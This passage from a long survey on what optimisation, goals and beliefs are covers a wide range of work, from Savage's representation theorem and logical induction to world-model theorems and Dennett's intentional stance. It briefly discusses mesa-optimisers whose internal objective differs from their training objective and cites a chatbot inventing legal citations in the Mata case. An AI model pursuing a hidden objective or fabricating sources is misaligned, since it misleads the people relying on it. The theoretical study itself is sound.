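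In a toy model of the ball in the valley, the ball starts at one of eight heights, and the molecules around it always start in the same arrangement. The ball rolls to the bottom, and friction turns its energy into heat. Two different exact states never lead to the same exact state, so there must be eight final states. The ball is in the same place in all of them, but the molecules are arranged differently in each. The eight starting states therefore become one only if we record the ball's position and ignore the molecules.

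The target is large when measured by the volume of exact states. Warm molecules have far more possible arrangements than cool ones, so almost all exact states with a given total energy have the ball near the bottom and the surroundings slightly warmer. Flint does not count the universe as an optimising system when it drifts towards disorder, because disordered states make up nearly all the possible ones, and by the same reasoning he would have to exclude the ball.

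So "small" makes sense only after some coarse-graining, which for the ball means ignoring the molecules. Yudkowsky had made a related point about a switch that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing the switch into the correct position removes one bit of disorder from it, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. We count this as optimisation because we care about the switch and not about the photon. He argues that optimisation would be impossible if we cared equally about every physical detail.

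This explains how optimisation is compatible with physics, but it makes optimisation depend on what somebody cares about. If we could group states however we liked, we could repeat Putnam's trick by dividing a rock's possible states at noon into a thousand groups, putting everything those states lead to by 12:07 into one group, and declaring that the rock had hit a small target. In practice we have less freedom. The position of a ball is a natural variable to record because it affects what the ball does next and we can describe it without knowing where the ball will end up. These criteria rule out groupings made after the fact, but they leave us free to record either the positions of billiard balls or their speeds.

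Whether a system counts as optimising can also depend on how long we observe it. Flint notes that any of his systems, sealed in a chamber for long enough, will run out of power and decay. He suggests either supplying power from outside or asking only whether the system approaches its target within a certain period. *Defining optimization* describes a similar problem in systems whose possible paths eventually spread out over all their states, and suggests that optimisation may be a temporary property of a path.

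### Search with an explicit objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by what happens inside it. A system qualifies if it searches through a set of options, such as actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The bottle cap doesn't qualify because it runs no search, and as far as anyone knows, the liver doesn't run one either. A person optimised the cap by looking for a shape that would hold water in. Similarly, a training algorithm optimises an ordinary image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier doesn't usually optimise anything itself.

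A neural network could still contain a search. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser. The network's internal objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose we train a network to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its behaviour fits the goal of reaching doors and the goal of reaching red things equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, its behaviour would depend on which objective it uses internally. This is why Hubinger and colleagues care about the mechanism, and why researchers have since looked for planning inside trained networks.

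Defining an optimiser by the algorithm it physically implements requires an account of when a physical system implements an algorithm. If implementation is as easy as Putnam thought, even a bottle cap implements a search algorithm and would count as an optimiser.

It is also unclear what counts as representing an objective explicitly. Flint's program includes a line that calculates (x² − 2)², but it never uses the result, because it needs only the slope. Deleting that line would remove the objective from the code without changing any of the estimates. If the formula for the slope represents the objective well enough, then a thermostat's rule for switching the heating on and off might also represent the objective of staying near 20 °C, and only the requirement for search would exclude the thermostat.

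Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes many systems because it requires both a search and an explicit objective. Trees don't search, and neither does a program that solves for a minimum in one step, even though it is certain to find the best answer. Evolution does something like a search, but it has no explicit objective. They use evolution as an analogy for a base optimiser and warn that the comparison fails under close scrutiny. They restrict their definition to search because they worry about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives. In a footnote, they say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this.

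### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), written partly in response to Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski argues that people use "optimiser" for two different things, selection and control. A selection process tries out options, scores them and outputs a good one, as an algorithm does when it tests many settings for a neural network. A control system has only one attempt and must steer as it goes, like a heat-seeking missile. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection.

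Yudkowsky's measure is easier to apply to selection than to the missile. In selection, the options and the objective are explicit, so we can compare the result with a randomly chosen option. The missile takes only one path, so to measure its optimisation power we have to decide what else might have happened. We may also have to infer its objective, which may not be written anywhere in its mechanism.

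On Demski's account, a bottle cap is barely a controller, because it has no real way of sensing or acting. A thermostat is a simple controller, and a plant is like a very complicated thermostat. A guided missile probably steers by a formula instead of comparing plans. If so, Hubinger and colleagues would deny that it is an optimiser, even though it is very good at hitting its target and may contain a model of where the target is. A chess program both controls a real game, in which it can't take back a move, and chooses each move by searching through many possible ones.

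A search like this can only be as good as the model it uses. We would rate Levine's drone with the faulty map highly as a selector but poorly as a controller.

Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control precise, and none worked. One was based on feedback. Selection often comes with perfect feedback on every option, but training algorithms often get noisy feedback, and giving a thermostat a perfect thermometer wouldn't turn it into a selector. Another was that only the final result matters in selection, whereas every choice matters in control. A gambler choosing between slot machines fits this idea of control, since every pull costs money. But natural selection never stops to output a final result, and Demski still considers it selection. Demski suggests that the two may be ways of analysing a system instead of types of system, and admits to remaining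 somewhat confused.

*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* divides the cases by why a system achieves its outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide the system's behaviour, or a process may have selected the behaviour because it leads to that outcome, as with bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. The two often occur together, because every system that optimises by prediction ultimately came from a process of selection.

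The next table applies three of the definitions to the same cases.

| Case | Does better than if it were missing | Flint's definition | Hubinger and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap, for keeping water in | Yes | No | No |
| Liver, for its owner's income | Yes | No answer for a single part | No |
| Thermostat with heater and room | Yes | Yes | No |
| Growing tree | Yes | Yes | No |
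| Square-root program | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the slope is enough to represent the objective |
| One-step minimiser | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Chess program against a weaker player | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go player with a master behind him | No | Yes, perhaps only against a weaker player | Yes, if his brain searches |

If we assume that the cap and the liver don't optimise and that the Go player does, the comparison with a missing system gives the wrong answer in all three cases. Flint's definition does better on these, but it counts the ball in the valley as optimising and has trouble with the one-step minimiser. Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes the cap, the liver and the ball, but it also excludes the minimiser and perhaps a guided missile. How serious these errors are depends on what the definition is for. To predict whether something will keep pushing towards an outcome when people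 get in its way, we need to know how robust it is, and search is only one way to achieve robustness. To predict what it will do in circumstances it has never met, knowing what it searches for would be more useful.

### Measures since 2023

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it gives the second-best of three outcomes the same score whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that also uses utilities. This is difficult because utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit, so the measure mustn't depend on which zero and unit are chosen.

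One attempt sets the utility of the worst outcome to zero and measures the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 3 are equally likely by default, and someone achieves the best. The share is 3/4, which gives a score of about 0.4 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening lowers the share to 1,003/3,004 and raises the score to about 1.6 bits. The attempt fails because an outcome that can't happen changes the score.

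*Optimisation Measures* (2023) explains why the search is hard. It lists six conditions a measure should meet. The score should vary smoothly and not depend on the unit or the zero of utility. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged and rise when expected utility rises. An action's score should also be the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' scores. The post proves that any measure meeting all six is just expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit. This will disappoint anyone hoping for a new quantity comparable to Claude Shannon's measure of information.

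Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that drops the condition about averages. It is based on how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes from the default, but it counts only the smallest shift that would have raised expected utility as much. If someone repairs a leaking roof and also rearranges the furniture, and nobody cares where the furniture is, only the repair counts.

A reader questioned whether such measures should follow expected utility. If a dull job would pay more than successfully robbing someone at gunpoint, the job has to score higher, though the robbery seems much harder to pull off. One reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. The choice seems to be between measuring how difficult an outcome is to achieve and how much somebody wants it, and the word "optimisation" covers both.

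Flint's dimensions have also been hard to quantify. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) defines robustness and retargetability in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Every possible disturbance to the grid is easy to list. Altair notes in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* that in the physical world, moving a single particle on the other side of the planet rarely makes a difference, but it can if the particle becomes a cosmic ray that later flips a bit in the system's memory. Altair doubts that any single intuitive measure could summarise robustness to so many different disturbances.

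MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. Given a utility function, for each achievable level of expected utility, they find the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and skill. They then pick the policy that best predicts the system's actions, and the system's score depends on how accurate those predictions are. A clumsy agent can therefore score above zero even when it fails.

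Kenton and colleagues' mouse would score well for the goal of reaching cheese if it nearly always headed towards the cheese wherever we put it. A mouse that reliably ran away from cheese would score just as well, because it would be just as predictable and the levels of expected utility include the lowest. We would have to check separately whether the mouse was doing better or worse than chance. A rock can't score well by doing the only thing it can do, because we can predict that equally well without assuming a goal. But we can perfectly predict any system with real options by assigning it the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the measure is informative only if we have some independent reason to test one utility function and not another.

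## Theorems that infer beliefs and goals from behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues' measure is informative only if we already have a reason to test a particular utility function. Economists and philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by inferring an agent's utilities and credences together from its choices alone.

### Credences from choices

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. Suppose an agent prefers a day at the sea to a day at home, and doesn't care in itself whether a coin lands heads or tails. It is offered two bets. One gives it the sea on heads and home on tails, and the other gives it the reverse. If it has no preference between the bets, its credence in heads must be 0.5, because otherwise it would prefer the bet that gives it the sea on the likelier side.

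We can then use the coin to build a scale of utility. We set the sea at 1 and home at 0. If the agent is indifferent between a day at a museum and tossing the coin for the sea or home, the museum is worth 0.5. An option it values as much as a coin toss between the museum and the sea is worth 0.75, and so on. We can now measure its credence in any other event, such as a certain horse winning a race. If the agent is indifferent between something worth 0.75 and a bet that brings the sea if the horse wins and home if it loses, its credence in the horse winning is 0.75.

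Leonard Savage gave the best-known theorem of this kind, which philosophers call a representation theorem, in 1954. For Savage, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. He assumed that the agent can rank all possible acts and that its ranking obeys certain axioms. For instance, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, and swapping a consequence for a better one must never make an act worse. Savage proved that such an agent ranks acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The ranking determines a single probability function, which serves as the agent's credences, and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit.

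Even with ten states and ten consequences, the ranking has to cover 10¹⁰ (ten billion) acts, including some that nobody could offer, such as a day at the sea in a state where the sea has dried up. The theorem's purpose is also unclear. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* argues that decision theorists have seldom separated measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about what rational belief is like. Only measurement matters for finding out what a machine believes.

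### The same choices from different credences

Savage's single probability function is less informative than it looks. Suppose there are two states, rain and dry. One agent has a credence of 0.5 in each. A second has a credence of 0.25 in rain and 0.75 in dry, but values everything three times as much when it rains. The table compares how they value two acts.

| | Utility if rain | Utility if dry | First agent | Second agent |
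|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 2 = 9 |
| Act B | 5 | 6 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5 | 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 6 = 8.25 |

The second agent's total for every act is 1.5 times the first agent's, so the two agents always choose alike. Watching them learn doesn't distinguish them either, because if both see a weather report and revise their credences by the standard rule, the ratio between their totals is still the same for every act.

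Savage gets a unique answer because he considers only utility functions that give a consequence the same utility in every state. We can't tell from an agent's preferences whether its utilities are like this. His axioms require the agent to rank consequences in the same order whether it rains or not, but tripling all the utilities when it rains doesn't change that order. Describing consequences more fully, for example by replacing "an umbrella" with "a dry walk home", might not stop their value from depending on the state. Someone who gets gloomy in the rain might value every treat more on a wet day, however we described the treats.

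### Are credences real?

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raised another objection to the theorem. If an agent has credences p, we can define new ones, c = 9p + 1, which run from 1 to 10. Rain and dry now get 5.5 each, which add up to 11, so the new credences break the laws of probability. But they also fit the agent's choices if, for each state, we multiply the utility by c and then subtract the utility once. Act A then scores (55 − 10) + (11 − 2) = 54, which is nine times its expected utility. The same is true of every other act, so the acts keep the same order. Zynda concluded that the theorem shows only that we can describe the agent as having probabilistic credences, and that we need a further argument to treat those credences as real. We could instead treat as real only what all the possible descriptions share, but Zynda thought this would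 leave little more than the agent's ranking of events by how confident it is of them.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends the view that credences are real states of an agent that help to cause its preferences. On this view, they are probably patterns of connection in the brain, and the numbers are only our way of describing them. On the usual scale for length, the numbers add when we lay two sticks end to end. If we instead gave a stick of x metres the number 10ˣ, the numbers would multiply. Sticks of 1 and 2 metres would get 10 and 100, and laid end to end they would get 10 × 100 = 1,000. Both scales describe the same lengths. Zynda's scale from 1 to 10 is similarly harmless, because a fixed formula converts each credence and the changed rule compensates for the conversion.

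The realist can't dismiss the two agents in the rain so easily. They would count as two descriptions of one mind only if one formula translated their credences and a separate one translated their utilities. No formula can translate the utilities, because a consequence worth 10 to the first agent is worth 30 to the second in the rain but 10 when it is dry. So the agents have different minds but make the same choices. Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. An agent might have a credence of about 0.71 in both rain and dry but, out of caution, weigh outcomes by the squares of its credences, so that both weights are 0.5.

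This seems a good answer to Zynda's example, but it means that choices alone don't settle what an agent believes. The realist needs other evidence, such as what caused the credence. If the agent counted past days and found that half were wet, that is evidence that its credence is 0.5 rather than 0.25. We might be able to find the count in a machine, but we would need to know which of its states record it.

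### Certainty about every logical truth

An agent that fits Savage's theorem is also certain of every truth of logic and mathematics. A ticket that pays £10 if 91 is prime pays nothing in every possible state, because 91 is 7 × 13 in all of them. Savage defines an act as a list of what the agent gets in each state, so the ticket is the same act as a blank piece of paper. His framework therefore cannot represent someone who would pay 50p for the ticket before doing the division.

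No finite machine can meet this ideal. Even if none of the questions involve mathematics, a table with a probability for every combination of answers to 300 yes-or-no questions has 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the questions include arithmetic, the task is impossible in principle, because no program can compute credences that are 1 for every statement provable from the usual axioms and 0 for every statement they refute. The ideal is also a poor guide to what real machines do. An agent with ideal credences would know whether White can force a win at chess as soon as it knew the rules, so it would have no reason to search through moves.

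*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) offered a standard that a program can meet. Its algorithm gives every statement in a formal language a credence and revises it each day while a separate process slowly lists theorems. The paper treats each credence as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. Traders are programs that choose what to buy or sell based on the prices, and their running time on day *n* is polynomial in *n*. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

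For example, a trader might notice that no even number above 2 is prime. If the statement "the nth even number above 2 is not prime" cost 0.6 on day n, the trader could buy one share each day and eventually gain 0.4 on each. So these prices must approach 1, even if the process that lists theorems takes far longer to reach each statement. If no quick method predicts certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" must settle near 0.1. To find such prices, the algorithm simulates more and more traders on limited budgets, combines them into one, and sets prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. In the limit, the credences obey the laws of probability.

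All of this, however, concerns only the long run. We could replace the prices for the first billion days with nonsense and the algorithm would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a billion days. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the credences of a machine that has run for a finite time. The algorithm shows that uncertainty about mathematics can follow principles, but it is much too slow to use. It also starts with credences already attached to statements, so it doesn't help us find out which states of a physical machine are credences.

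### Wanting something or wanting its opposite

Unlike Savage's agent, people often fail to choose what they themselves consider best, so researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer what people want from their behaviour, have to allow for mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy for how to act. The planner includes any biases the agent has. A pair fits the agent if the planner, given that reward function, produces the agent's policy.

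They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The counterfactual condition, which ruled out Putnam's original mapping for the rock, therefore does not help here. The table gives four pairs that fit a mouse that always heads for the cheese.

| What the mouse wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Cheese | It picks the best action for getting what it wants |
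| No cheese | It picks the worst action for getting what it wants |
| Nothing | It heads for the cheese whatever it wants |
| To do exactly what it does at each moment | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

A planner that ignores the reward function fits with any reward function at all, so the mouse could equally want to build cathedrals.

The natural response is to choose the simplest pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the pair that the shortest program outputs. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pairs for the mouse that wants nothing and the mouse that wants to do exactly what it does each consist of the policy plus a short instruction, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of any pair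 adds only two minus signs.

The pair that most people would accept for a human is probably more complex, because it has to separate mistakes from preferences. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate account of their planning would have to include the size of this effect, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the accepted pair is more complex, but they don't prove it. The rest of their case also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right pair has a one-symbol name.

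If an assistant knows only a person's policy, then whatever it does, there is some reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the assistant's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose making further assumptions about the agent. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Since they can't choose between the pairs by observation alone, they must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Dennett's intentional stance includes the assumption that the system is rational. Many researchers assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. This excludes the mouse that hates cheese and plans as badly as possible. But if a person keeps making the same mistake,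 the assumption implies that they wanted the result. A weaker assumption might avoid this, but no amount of behaviour could show that it was the right one.

The mouse that hates cheese is probably not always a real alternative. A chess program that gives worse moves higher scores and plays the move with the lowest score isn't irrationally pursuing high scores. Reversing both the scores and the rule for using them is like measuring depth instead of height, and the realist's test for credences would count it as a change of notation. The difference becomes real when someone uses the reward function for another purpose, such as guiding an assistant, which would take the mouse's hatred of cheese at face value and remove the cheese.

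### Every good regulator

Other theorems start from an agent's success instead of its preferences. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, a disturbance affects the system, the regulator responds, and the system and regulator together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the outcome's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

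Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same disturbance in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could make the result more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. For instance, shifting two outcomes from 60:40 to 70:30 lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.88. The best regulators therefore never mix responses that lead to different outcomes, and mixing responses that lead to the same outcome is needlessly complicated. So the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each disturbance. Conant and Ashby call this assignment of responses to disturbances a model.

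Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the regulator's response could be the same every time. If a cellar stays at 12 °C in any weather as long as its vent is shut, a regulator that always keeps the vent shut makes the temperature perfectly predictable, and so counts as a model of the weather by this standard. A brick in the vent would also count, so the theorem fails the demand that a definition exclude rocks, at least if having such a model is supposed to be a step towards belief.

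### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, require more of the agent, which must have low regret after many different changes to its environment and is told what has changed. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected utility and the best possible. They prove that anyone who knows the agent's policy after every such change can work out an approximate causal model of the environment, and an exact one if the agent is optimal. The basic theorem covers decisions that don't affect the things the agent is uncertain about, and it requires that the best decision depend on what has changed.

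Suppose an agent bets on whether frost will form in a greenhouse with its vent open, and gains 1 if it is right. Let p be the unknown probability of frost. We tell the agent that we will open the vent, and that with probability q we will also frost the leaves with a freezing spray. The probability of frost is then q + (1 − q)p. As we raise q from zero, an optimal agent switches from betting against frost to betting on it when the probability of frost reaches 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2.

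If we repeat this with the vent shut, we learn whether the vent affects the frost. If we spray the leaves and ask for bets on the vent, the agent's bets won't change, because frost doesn't open vents. We can therefore tell from its choices which way the causation runs. In the general proof, we find the other probabilities from switching points in a similar way. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions whose effects influence how well the agent does.

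### Agents that achieve many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and follows a fixed policy without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve now, next or eventually, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order, then return to its charger. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

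The theorem assumes only competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible chance is 0.5, it must succeed with a probability of at least 0.4. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of the probability P of every transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

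To see why, take the mouse on the icy floor, which reaches the right-hand square with probability 0.75 when it tries to go right. Suppose it can always walk back to the middle and must try to go right 100 times. We let it choose between two goals, reaching the right-hand square at most r times or more than r times, and it must commit to one with its first move.

When r is small, an optimal mouse chooses "more than r successes". It switches when r reaches 75, the median number of successes, and 75 out of 100 gives us the probability of success.

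A less competent mouse may switch too early or too late, but not by much. At r = 90, succeeding more than 90 times is so unlikely that choosing it would break the competence condition. Each attempt involves two sub-goals and the commitment adds one, so a goal with 100 attempts has depth 201. At that depth, the error is at most 0.04 for an optimal mouse and 0.06 for one with δ = 0.5. Even with δ = 0.9, goals of depth 20,001 reduce the error to about 0.014.

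In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) found that much simpler choices are enough. We can ask the mouse to choose between succeeding several times in a row and failing once. An optimal mouse prefers four successes in a row (probability 0.32) to one failure (0.25), but prefers one failure to five successes in a row (0.24). From these two choices alone, we can infer that its chance of success lies between 0.72 and 0.76.

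The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for what happens immediately after its first action, its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They also tested agents that break the competence condition, training them on random wanderings through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny.

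Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. Above that, a mouse could choose its first move by tossing a coin, and we could infer nothing from it. The extension even covers agents that can't tell any of the states apart, because a mouse wandering blindly will eventually make its 100 attempts anyway and so needs knowledge only for its first move. The goals also refer to the squares themselves, so the mouse may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the mouse could see, the mouse could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities.

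### A model of the world or a belief about it

Savage's theorem fits credences to an agent's preferences whether or not those credences are accurate, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities, because only an agent that acts in line with them can be competent. Levine's drone, whose map marks a highway as the delivery address, would fail too many goals to count as competent. Their theorem therefore recovers something closer to knowledge than to belief, and it does not apply to a thoroughly mistaken agent.

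Richens and colleagues note that we can change this by requiring the agent to do well according to its own model of the world instead of in the world itself. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model, even if it is wrong, and requires less rationality than Savage's axioms. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which is what we wanted to establish. They also point out that the original theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

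In both theorems, someone gives the agent a description of its goal or of what has changed, and we learn about the agent by varying that description. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that get no such description and must rely on their own experience. Whatever such an agent knows about its situation must be in its memory, so this case concerns its internal states more directly.

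In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) object that theorems of this kind put no restriction on the mapping from an agent's internal states to the model. They compare the theorems of Conant and Ashby, and of Richens and Everitt, to a triviality argument about neural networks. They accept that such theorems narrow down what a successful agent could be like. But the theorems leave open how the agent's physical states realise the model, and whether those states represent anything. Geiger and colleagues' own account of implementation, causal abstraction, is based on what happens when we intervene on those states.

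The objection applies only in part to the 2025 theorem. The same procedure works for every agent, and the information comes from the agent's choices rather than from a mapping tailored to it. That makes the procedure much better than Putnam's labels for the rock. But Richens and colleagues also infer that the activations of any sufficiently capable network must encode a world model, since the activations determine the policy. This is true in a weak sense. We could "decode" the mouse's 0.75 from its brain by simulating the whole brain, offering the simulation the choice for every value of r and noting where it switches, even if no part of the brain stood for 0.75.

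Suppose one program stores the number 0.75 and uses it to calculate which goal is more likely to succeed. Another stores a long table of goals and first moves that a programmer worked out in advance. Both make the same choices, so we would extract the same model from both. If we changed the stored number to 0.6, the first program would switch at 60 instead of 75, and its other choices about that square would change to match. Changing one entry in the second program's table would change only one choice.

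## Fitting a model of an agent to a physical system

The program that stores the number 0.75 and the program with the long table make the same choices, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. Under Dennett's intentional stance, the difference between them may not matter. If we can predict both programs equally well by supposing that they believe a step to the right works three times in four, then both believe it, whatever is inside them. Several researchers have formalised this idea by fitting a model of an agent to a physical system and asking how good the fit is, and how much of it is due to whoever chose the model.

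### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we calculate its next state from its voltages and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designers intended and read its program. Most human opponents can use only the intentional stance, in which we assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and predict that it will make a good move.

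Critics object that this makes belief depend on how much the observer can calculate, which was also the weakness of Yudkowsky's test for optimisation. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who predict people's behaviour using only physics. A woman answers the phone, hears that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martians reach the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, and the human's success looks like magic to them. Dennett concludes that they are missing something objective. The husband could take many routes and buy the wine in many shops, and only the description in terms of beliefs and desires captures what these possibilities have in common.

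In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained that the Martians miss patterns that are real. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose a picture of black and white stripes consists of 900 dots, nine of which are the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, while stating the rule for the stripes and the positions of the nine errors takes about 90 bits plus the length of the rule. This shorter description exists whether or not an observer chooses to look for the stripes. If someone recoloured every dot by tossing a coin, there would almost certainly be no such description.

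Predictions from the intentional stance can fail. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) cites the American court case *Mata*, in which lawyers expected a chatbot not to invent legal citations because it "knew" the real ones, but it invented them anyway. The paper concludes that the chatbot was pursuing likely text rather than truth. That explanation still attributes a goal to the chatbot. The case counts against the beliefs and desires the lawyers attributed to it, but a different set might have predicted the result.

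Dennett's answer works well for the Martians, but it relies on comparing the lengths of descriptions. Those lengths depend on the language we use and on how much calculation we allow without counting it.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and compares two families of explanation. A device is a rule that takes what has happened so far and directly gives the next output, or a probability for each possible output. An agent has a goal and usually, but not always, picks one of the best actions for reaching it. Let D be the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the devices, and A the same average over all the agents. If the observer starts with no preference between the families, then

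probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D).

Suppose a mouse runs through a maze, passes ten different junctions and takes the turn towards the cheese at each one. A device here is a list of turns, one for each junction. The two turns at each junction are equally likely in advance, so D = (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

For the agents, suppose the maze contains four things that the mouse might want, all equally likely. We don't know how often the mouse makes mistakes, so we treat every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average probability of ten correct turns is then 1/11. We ignore the goals other than cheese because they fit the run badly. Multiplying 1/11 by the 1/4 chance that the mouse wants cheese gives A = 1/44. The probability that the mouse is an agent is 1,024/(1,024 + 44), or 0.96.

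An observer who starts out thinking that only one system in a hundred is an agent would get 0.19 from the same run. More evidence would eventually outweigh that difference, but the result also depends on what we let devices respond to. Suppose they respond to which side smells more strongly of cheese, instead of to the particular junction. There are then only two situations, and if each came up five times, D = 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The probability of an agent falls to 0.45, even for the observer who started with no preference.

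Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and devices could respond to the triangle's last move and the square in front of it.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
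| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another, if agents can't change goals | Device | 1 trillion to 1 |
| The same path, if agents can change goals | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |

The first four verdicts match what most people would say. In the last two rows, the observers see the same path but are almost certain of opposite conclusions. They disagree about what agents are like, so further observation of the same kind may only make each more confident.

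Including every possible program as a device, and giving shorter programs more weight, would not avoid these choices, because a program can contain a planner. A "device" whose program finds the best route to the cheese and follows it is effectively an agent, and its description is longer than the agent description only by the fixed length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider giving less weight to slow programs. But their formula doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. The Martians would presumably set these penalties differently from us, and Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective.

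### Mapping physical states to beliefs

Orseau and colleagues' method uses only behaviour. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start from a system's internal states instead. They define a machine as a set of states and a rule for how each input changes the state. To interpret the machine, we choose a model of a hidden world that might produce its inputs, and a map that assigns each state y a credence ψ(h | y) in each hypothesis h about that world. If φ(s | h) is the probability of input s when h is true, the map is consistent if, whenever input s can take the machine from y to y′,

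ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / (the sum of ψ(k | y) φ(s | k) over all hypotheses k).

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, applied to a world that doesn't change. A more general version allows the world to change.

A counter starts at 0, goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. We can interpret it as trying to find out whether the coin lands heads three times in four or one time in four. If it shows k, we assign it a credence of 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ) in the first hypothesis, which gives 0.5 at 0, 0.75 at 1 and 0.9 at 2. When the counter moves from 1 to 2, Bayes' theorem requires the new credence to be (0.75 × 0.75)/(0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9, so the map from counter readings to credences is consistent.

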